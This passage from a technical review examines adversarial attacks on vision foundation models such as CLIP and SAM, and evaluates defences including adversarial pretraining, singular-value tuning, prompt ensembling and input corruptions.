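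In practice, improving adversarial robustness usually worsens other aspects of performance. Liu and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and found that adversarial training improved adversarial robustness but worsened results on most datasets of naturally shifted images. The resulting features relied more on shape, as human vision does, but generalised poorly to many real changes.

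### Web-scale pretraining with attacks

If broad data merely fail to remove the weakness, then keeping the data broad and adding attacks to the training should help. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did this with a CLIP model, which they call ΔCLIP. Ordinary CLIP training uses clean images, whereas ΔCLIP's training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(t)\big)\Big],$$

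where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the image encoder $f_\theta$, $g(t)$ is the encoded caption, and $L$ is the matching loss. For every batch, the training program first searches for perturbations that make images match the wrong captions, then adjusts the encoder to restore the correct matches.

The images come from DataComp-1B, a collection from the web. Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it. They trained the image encoder in three stages:

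1. about 5.1 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, with two attack steps and a budget of 4/255
2. 512 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, with three attack steps and the same budget
3. 128 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels, with four attack steps and a budget of 8/255

Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, because every attack step requires another pass through the network. Most of the training therefore used small images and weak attacks, which reduced the computation.

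They compared ΔCLIP with OpenAI's ordinary CLIP and with TeCoA and FARE, two models made by briefly giving OpenAI's CLIP adversarial training on ImageNet alone. The table gives accuracy on each test dataset without further training, first on clean images and then under strong image-specific attacks with a budget of 4/255. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

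| Model | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | ObjectNet | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6 → 0 | 79.4 → 0 | 71.7 → 0 | 61.4 → 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 → 42.5 | 37.8 → 8.5 | 39.6 → 13.1 | 22.5 → 6.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 → 35.4 | 63.8 → 12.7 | 43.9 → 9.7 | 18.2 → 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 → 60.0 | 91.7 → 88.0 | 63.3 → 42.9 | 37.8 → 5.0 |

OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero under attack. ΔCLIP also learned from web-scale data, but it kept most of its accuracy on three of the four datasets. A broadly pretrained model can evidently still be considerably robust.

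Broad training data may even help once the training includes attacks. TeCoA and FARE are fairly robust on ImageNet, the dataset used for their adversarial training, but lose most of their accuracy under attack on images of cars. Wang and colleagues think these two models overfit to ImageNet, while ΔCLIP was trained on attacks against a much wider range of images. A clear exception is EuroSAT, where ΔCLIP scored only 5.0 per cent under attack, less than TeCoA or FARE, so broad adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness on every dataset.

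The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder than the other three models, different training images, partly synthetic captions and an additional captioning loss. Its small loss of accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs may therefore understate how much robustness reduces accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, ΔCLIP scored 46.1 per cent and OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.5 per cent, although Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's private training data give CLIP an advantage on that test. Comparing ΔCLIP with an ordinary model that has the same encoder and training data would show the actual reduction.

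A later stage of the same project shows the trade-off in models that differ in fewer ways. Wang and colleagues built two versions of the vision-language model LLaVA on ΔCLIP, training one on clean images and the other on images attacked at 8/255. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the version trained on attacked images scored lower on clean images (69.5 against 74.8 per cent) but higher under attacks at 8/255 (52.4 against 41.1 per cent).

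These attacks were image-specific, so their results also limit how much damage a universal perturbation of the same size could do. If the attacks on ΔCLIP came close to the worst case, no universal perturbation at 4/255 should reduce its ImageNet accuracy much below 60 per cent. Most universal attacks on SAM use larger perturbations, of 8/255 or 10/255, and the ImageNet result doesn't limit the damage those could do.

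No one seems to have published a comparable adversarial pretraining of a SAM model. But Long and colleagues report an improvement from adapting 512 singular values of SAM after pretraining, which suggests that SAM's broad training has not made the weakness permanent.

### What a shared base passes on

Attacks transfer from public SAM to models adapted from it, which supports the claim that broad pretraining spreads the weakness. By contrast, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, the PGD perturbations that ruined the U-Net lowered the Dice scores of five independent medical networks with other architectures by only 1.6 to 3.1 points. The five mostly didn't share the weakness that the attack had found in the U-Net, though they weren't necessarily robust to other attacks.

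Separate training does not always give this much protection. The same study used VAFA, an attack that changes the frequencies in a scan rather than limiting how much each pixel value can change. VAFA perturbations computed on the U-Net lowered the scores of the other five networks by about 16 to 28 points. Separately trained networks evidently share some weaknesses, just as some patterns transfer between separately trained CLIP encoders.

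A shared base model can spread robustness as well as weakness, depending on how its developers trained it. Wang and colleagues trained one version of LLaVA on clean images, so its only adversarial training was what came with ΔCLIP. Under attacks at 4/255, it still scored 59.6 per cent on VQAv2, while a LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP scored 0.3 per cent.

A broad model also lets a single adversarial pattern work on more kinds of image. SAM handles street scenes, rooms and portraits with the same weights, so the DarkSAM pattern computed from COCO could make click prompts fail on all four test datasets. If a separate network handled each kind of image, an attacker might need several patterns, even if each network was as vulnerable as SAM.

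### Varying breadth and objective separately

The evidence favours the view that broad pretraining fails to remove a common weakness and then spreads it. It does not exclude a smaller effect in which breadth makes universal perturbations stronger, because no study has varied breadth alone. The experiment would need four networks with the same encoder, decoder and promptable segmentation task:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
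|---|---|---|
| Street scenes from SA-1B | narrow, ordinary | narrow, adversarial |
| Random images from SA-1B | broad, ordinary | broad, adversarial |

Drawing both the narrow and the broad collection from SA-1B would keep mask quality similar. Both should contain the same number of images and masks, so that the amount of data doesn't vary with its breadth. The encoders would have to start from random weights, or from masked-autoencoder training on their own collections, because with the usual pretrained weights even the narrow networks would have learned from broad data.

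The attacker would compute a separate universal perturbation for each network, using the same feature loss and the same 100 street scenes. The test would use other street scenes, which are familiar to all four networks, and should cover several budgets and repeated training runs. The optimisation should continue until further steps add no damage. Otherwise a difference between the networks could merely reflect how quickly the attack works on each, as seems to have happened with the older attacks on SAM 3.

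Let $D$ be the share of the clean mIoU that the perturbation removes. If breadth creates the weakness, then

$$D(\text{broad, ordinary})\gg D(\text{narrow, ordinary}).$$

If broad pretraining merely fails to remove the weakness, these two values should be similar, and $D(\text{broad, adversarial})$ should be much lower than both. Testing on indoor scenes and portraits would also show whether adversarial training on broad data protects unfamiliar images better than adversarial training on street images does. The comparison of ΔCLIP with TeCoA and FARE suggests that it does.

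## What defences have achieved

The most established defence is adversarial training, the method behind ΔCLIP. It puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta)\Big],$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for its error. Each adjustment of the weights can create new weak spots, so the training program has to search for new perturbations at every step.

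### Training against one shared pattern

A developer who fears only universal perturbations can move the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(w,\,x+\delta)\big].$$

Defending against universal perturbations should be easier than defending against perturbations chosen separately for each image. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the pixel values of image $x$. When the budget $\varepsilon$ is small, an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image raises the average error by about $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|g(x)\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A universal perturbation raises it by only about $\varepsilon\,\|\mathbb{E}\,g(x)\|_1$, which is already small if the gradients of different images cancel when averaged, whereas limiting the per-image attack requires training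 to shrink the gradient of every image.

The three images with sensitivities (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2) are an extreme case. Separate perturbations raise their total error by $10\varepsilon$, while a shared one achieves nothing. A network could therefore resist universal perturbations and still be easy to attack one image at a time. (The approximation ignores curvature, which gives the universal attacker back some power.)

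Defending against a shared pattern also takes less computation. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) updates the pattern with one simple step alongside the weights, and reports that this is enough to harden classifiers against universal perturbations. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* explains that one image with a very large error could dominate these updates, so the method caps each image's error at a fixed value. An image above the cap adds nothing to the gradient, and the pattern develops against images the network still classifies correctly.

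Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had less success when they retrained VGG-F on a fixed pool of patterns. A network can learn to ignore ten particular patterns while staying sensitive to others. A pattern that changes with every batch exploits whatever sensitivity remains.

Between the two kinds of training lies a compromise in which each group of $s$ images shares a perturbation:

$$R_s=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\ell(x_i+\delta)\Big],\qquad R_{\text{uni}}\le R_s\le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

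With $s=1$ this is the image-specific risk, and larger groups bring it closer to the universal risk. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) trains networks to minimise a tight upper bound on the universal risk. It found ordinary adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, which the inequality helps explain. But ordinary adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more than necessary, because it also protects against perturbations tailored to each image, which a universal attacker can't use. Shared training lost less accuracy on image classification. On high-resolution semantic segmentation, the closest of these tasks to SAM's, it was more robust than ordinary adversarial training at the same clean performance.

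The best result is on a much smaller problem. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) trains a network with a separate pattern for each class. On CIFAR-10, a universal attack at 8/255 lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. A CIFAR-10 image has about a thousandth as many values as a SAM input, and SAM has no classes to assign patterns to.

A version for SAM could work on the features instead. Let $\phi_0$ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $\phi_w$ a copy that the developer trains:

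$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\phi_w(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

This reverses Croce and Hein's attack by training the new encoder to give an attacked image the features that SAM gives the clean one. The mask decoder can therefore stay unchanged, and training requires no prompts or masks. The developer would also have to train on clean images to keep their features from drifting. The defences researchers have tried on SAM change far fewer weights.

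### Robust SAM and its 512 numbers

Long and colleagues built Robust SAM to resist their own attack, which works against both click and box prompts. The attack first sets each of the encoder's feature channels to zero in turn and measures how much the masks change. It then selects the channels that rank in the top five for influence with both clicks and boxes, which is at most five of SAM's 256 channels, and pushes their values towards their negatives.

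An attack counts as successful here if SAM's masks for a click and for a box both overlap the clean masks by less than half. At 16/255, the cross-prompt attack succeeded on 75.6 per cent of SA-1B images. An attack computed with boxes succeeded on 44.5 per cent, and one computed with clicks on 3.3 per cent. On SAM 2, the cross-prompt attack succeeded on 36.9 per cent. All of these perturbations are image-specific.

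The defence changes only the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's image encoder. It splits their weights into three matrices,

$$W=UPV^{\top},$$

and trains only the diagonal matrix $P$, whose entries are the singular values. Each entry controls how strongly the layer passes on one direction in the incoming features. Suppose that clean photographs have a component of 5 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and that the attack adds 3 to the second. Lowering that direction's multiplier from 1 to 0.1 reduces the attack's contribution to 0.3 and changes the clean features by only 0.09. If the attack adds its 3 to the first direction, however, no multiplier can remove it without also removing most of the photograph's content.

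Long and colleagues trained these 512 numbers on attacked images from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with annotated objects. They compared the result with other ways of adapting SAM to the same attacked images. The table gives the mIoU against the datasets' reference masks. The clean scores are for box prompts. The attacked scores are for the cross-prompt attack, and the paper doesn't separate them by prompt type.

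| Model | Values trained | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | SA-1B, clean | SA-1B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAM | none | 87.1 | 6.4 | 94.0 | 8.1 |
| MedSAM's method | 93.7 million | 38.2 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| SAM-Adapter | 351,500 | 57.9 | 25.3 | 49.4 | 16.9 |
| SAM-LoRA | 144,000 | 63.4 | 27.0 | 58.0 | 31.9 |
| SAM-COBOT | 1,300 | 61.1 | 30.4 | 59.4 | 34.8 |
| Robust SAM | 512 | 80.9 | 35.0 | 74.0 | 36.0 |

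Training fewer parameters almost always gave better scores. MedSAM's method, which retrains nearly the whole network, made masks much worse on clean images and barely improved them on attacked ones, probably because it overfitted to a small set of attacked photographs. Robust SAM gained at least 20 points against each of the three attacks on all four test datasets, although SAM-LoRA did better against the two weaker attacks on SA-1B.

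The abstract's description of Robust SAM as "maximally maintaining its original performance" is true only relative to the other methods. With box prompts, Robust SAM lost 6.2 points of clean mIoU on VOC, 14.6 on COCO and 20.0 on SA-1B. The loss was smallest on VOC, the dataset used for training, which suggests that the tuning makes SAM less general.

With clicks, the clean score rose instead, from 53.5 to 71.3 per cent on VOC and from 38.1 to 54.8 per cent on COCO. Resistance to noise can't explain better masks on clean images. More likely, VOC's annotations taught the model to return a whole object when a click is ambiguous. Some of the improvement under attack may have the same cause. Tuning the same 512 numbers on clean VOC images would show how much.

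The larger doubt is that Long and colleagues appear to have computed the attacks behind their reported scores on the original SAM rather than on Robust SAM. Robust SAM also learns from attacked images prepared in advance, whereas in adversarial training the attacks are updated as the weights change. An attacker who knows the 512 new values can compute an adaptive attack, one that takes the defence into account, by following the gradient through the tuned layers and using the directions that they still pass on. The transformer blocks before those layers are unchanged, so they are as sensitive as before. The 35.0 per cent on VOC is therefore an upper limit on how well Robust SAM withstands an adaptive attack at 16/255.

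Gebremedhin and colleagues ran the stricter kind of test on SAM 2.1-L. They tuned the singular values in the last block of its image encoder on cross-prompt attacks from 5,000 videos, then recomputed their own white-box attack against the tuned model. They trained separate models for perturbations of every frame at 8/255 and of the first frame at 4/255. Training them separately favours the defence somewhat, since a real developer doesn't know which budget an attacker will choose.

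### Realistic images instead of faint noise

In *ASAM*, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) also adapted SAM, but to improve its masks on ordinary images, although the model's name suggests a defence. They observe that adversarial training often makes vision models less accurate on clean images but can make language models more accurate. Their explanation is that adversarial text resembles real mistakes, such as misspellings, while faint pixel noise doesn't resemble anything a camera records.

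They therefore produce difficult images that look natural:

1. Convert a photograph from SA-1B into the internal code of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.
2. Shift the code slightly in the direction that most increases SAM's error.
3. Generate a new image from the shifted code, with an additional network that keeps the objects in line with their original masks.
4. Fine-tune SAM on the new images and the old masks.

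With box prompts, ASAM scored higher than SAM on all 14 test datasets, by an average of 1.3 points of mIoU. All of these tests used ordinary images. Li and colleagues did not report a score under attack, so ASAM's results are evidence only of better generalisation.

ASAM is also unlikely to resist attacks on the encoder. Li and colleagues trained only a few vectors in the mask decoder, about 0.001 per cent of SAM's parameters. The image encoder is the same as SAM's, so a universal perturbation computed on it distorts ASAM's features by the same amount. The new vectors would have to recover the masks from these distorted features.

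The paper's results on ordinary adversarial examples are more useful. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned SAM on images attacked with PGD, its average mIoU on clean images fell from 76.2 to 55.1 per cent. ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained on billions of samples, scored less than two points below OpenAI's CLIP on clean ImageNet photographs, though it has a larger encoder. SAM probably lost accuracy mostly because the tuning was brief and used a small part of SA-1B, but the loss shows that a developer can't add adversarial training at the end with so little tuning and keep accuracy on clean images.

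### Pruning, spatter and colour changes

Resistance to blur or bad weather does not make a model resistant to adversarial attacks. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses "robustness" for reliable output under ordinary degradation, such as lossy compression, and treats "security" against attacks separately. Long and colleagues cite another adapted SAM, by a different group, called RobustSAM, which is designed for degraded photographs. A buyer could not infer from a good score on fog or noise how that model behaves under an optimised pattern.

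To test defences against their attack on SAM 2, Zhou and colleagues corrupted frames carrying the UAP-SAM2 pattern with spatter, which imitates drops of liquid on the lens, and with a change in colour saturation. As the corruptions became more severe, SAM 2's score on clean DAVIS videos fell, while its score on attacked ones hardly changed. They conclude that the attack withstands defences that process the input.

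That conclusion is too broad, because neither corruption is designed to remove fine noise. Zhou and colleagues cite pixel deflection, a method designed to counter adversarial perturbations, as their example of such processing, but report no results for it. Their experiment shows only that corrupting the image in an unrelated way doesn't undo the attack.

They also tried pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights, in the hope that a simpler network would react less to small changes in the input. Removing 40 per cent of the weights considerably lowered SAM 2's score on clean images and left its score under attack about the same.

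*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* repeats both tests on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. Spatter and saturation lowered the clean mIoU from about 70 to 40 per cent, and the score under attack stayed below 15 per cent. Pruning 60 per cent of the weights lowered the clean score to less than 5 per cent. The network is then almost useless even without an attack, so we learn little about pruning as a defence. Removing a few per cent of the weights and then retraining the rest would be a fairer test.

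### Three defences for SAM 3

*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* tests two defences on images and one on video. It avoids corruptions as defences because they lower clean accuracy, which can hide whether they work. The table gives the average mask AP over the five image datasets, measured against their annotations. The old perturbation is the one computed on the undefended SAM 3.

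| Defence | Clean | Old perturbation | Recomputed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | not applicable |
| Several phrasings per concept | 16.55 | 2.03 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned detector | 60.62 | 20.84 | 32.28 |

The first defence, prompt ensembling, prompts the model with four versions of the same phrase: the original, and the original preceded by "a photo of", "all" or "the visible". It merges the resulting masks and keeps a candidate only if its average score exceeds the usual threshold. If a cat scores 0.9 for the original phrase but 0.3 for each of the other three, its average of 0.45 falls below the threshold and its mask is discarded.

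Something like this must happen often, because the ensemble loses almost three quarters of SAM 3's AP on clean images. The paper credits the ensemble with reducing the drop caused by the attack, but the drop is smaller only because the ensemble has so little AP left to lose. The attack removes 88 per cent of the ensemble's clean AP, compared with 68 per cent of the undefended model's. The test doesn't rule out all ensembles. "A photo of a cat" is an odd prompt for a model that outlines objects, and four well-chosen synonyms might preserve the clean AP.

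The second defence fine-tunes SAM 3's detector, including the layers that compute the presence score, on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The image and text encoders stay frozen. Training also includes phrases for concepts that aren't in the image, so the detector can't succeed by reporting every concept as present.

This preserves the clean AP but restores only about two points under the old perturbation. The attacked cgF1, which also counts false detections, falls from 20.49 to 17.21. Because the detector was fine-tuned on images carrying UCD perturbations, it would probably have learned to use the encoder's features if they still contained enough information about the objects. This result therefore adds to the evidence that most of the damage happens in the encoder, although a longer fine-tuning run might have recovered more.

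An attacker who knows about the defence can always reuse the old perturbation, which leaves 20.84 AP, so the defended model's AP under the strongest attack is at most that. The recomputed perturbation is weaker, leaving 32.28 AP, even though it was made with knowledge of the defence. The search for it evidently stopped too early or got stuck, perhaps because it was as short as the original search. Starting the new search from the old perturbation and keeping the strongest one found would have avoided the problem.

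For video, the team tested a filter that rejects unstable detections. It keeps an object only if the object's median score over several frames is above the threshold and its mask overlaps enough with the last accepted mask. As in their earlier video test, they attacked the first frames and measured the results on the clean frames that followed.

| Attacked frames | No filter, clean | No filter, attacked | Filter, clean | Filter, attacked |
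|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.45 | 43.45 | 31.44 | 28.90 |
| 7 | 48.26 | 42.95 | 31.41 | 30.86 |
| 14 | 53.94 | 43.58 | 38.32 | 37.21 |

With 14 attacked frames, the filter reduces the drop in AP from 10.36 points to 1.11. But it also lowers the clean AP so much that, even under attack, the model scores 37.21 AP with the filter and 43.58 without it. A smaller drop is therefore a misleading sign of success. The right comparison is between attacked scores with and without the filter, and the score is lower with the filter in all three rows.

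### What an attacker needs in practice

The studies of SAM 2 and SAM 3 add their patterns to digital frames just before the model processes them. In many applications, the image goes through other steps after the pattern is added and before it reaches the model.

Resizing an image can remove some perturbations. Halving a photograph's width and height by averaging blocks of two by two pixels erases a checkerboard of +10 and −10, but a pattern that is constant within each block keeps its full strength. An attacker who knows the final size can therefore enlarge the pattern first, as Croce and Hein did to fit photographs of different sizes. An unknown sequence of resizing steps is harder to prepare for. Jetley and colleagues' experiment on AlexNet suggests that this gives some protection, but a limited amount, since much stronger perturbations still worked.

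Cropping also gives some protection, which Croce and Hein reduced by computing most of their attack on random crops.

JPEG compression could remove more of the perturbation. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by 64 components from coarse to fine, and rounds them. At a medium quality setting, it rounds the finest brightness components to multiples of about 100 and the coarse ones to multiples of roughly 10 to 16. A perturbation that randomly adds or subtracts 10 at each pixel changes a typical component by about 10. In a smooth area such as the sky, its fine components would round to zero, but some of the coarse ones would survive.

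Even at the highest severity in Huang and colleagues' corruption test, JPEG compression lowered SAM's IoU on SA-1B by only about ten points. That makes it a more natural candidate defence than spatter, but the defence tests in the SAM 2 and SAM 3 attack papers don't include it.

Results at smaller budgets give a rough idea of how much damage a weakened pattern could still do. At 4/255, SAM 3 kept nearly all of its AP under UCD, but Zhou and colleagues report that UAP-SAM2 still lowered SAM 2's mIoU by more than 33 per cent on average. These patterns were optimised for the smaller budget, so a larger pattern that compression has partly erased would probably do less damage. An adaptive attacker, however, could include a smooth approximation of JPEG in the optimisation and favour coarse patterns that survive compression.

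A camera is a bigger obstacle because the attacker loses control over individual pixels. A printed pattern placed in the scene covers only part of the image. Its size and position in the image change with the camera's distance and angle, and its contrast changes with the lighting. An attacker who has broken into the video stream avoids these problems but has to keep altering frames, because SAM 3 retained most of its AP once the frames were clean again.

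Keeping a model's weights private also makes an attack harder, because the attacker must rely on perturbations transferring from another model. Zheng and colleagues suspect that transfer depends on how strongly the perturbation's features dominate those of clean images, and they add a term to their attack to strengthen the perturbation's features. Qin and colleagues caution that the early attacks on the encoder had not been shown to transfer to models adapted from SAM.

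Later attacks have narrowed that gap. Xia and colleagues made a private medical model fail almost completely using only the public SAM, though they used a new perturbation for each scan. The UCD pattern also worked on SAM 3.1. Secrecy protects a model better when its base model is also unfamiliar to the attacker. According to the paper on the cross-prompt attack against SAM 3, the attack's patterns may not work on conventional segmentation networks, or even on SAM and SAM 2.
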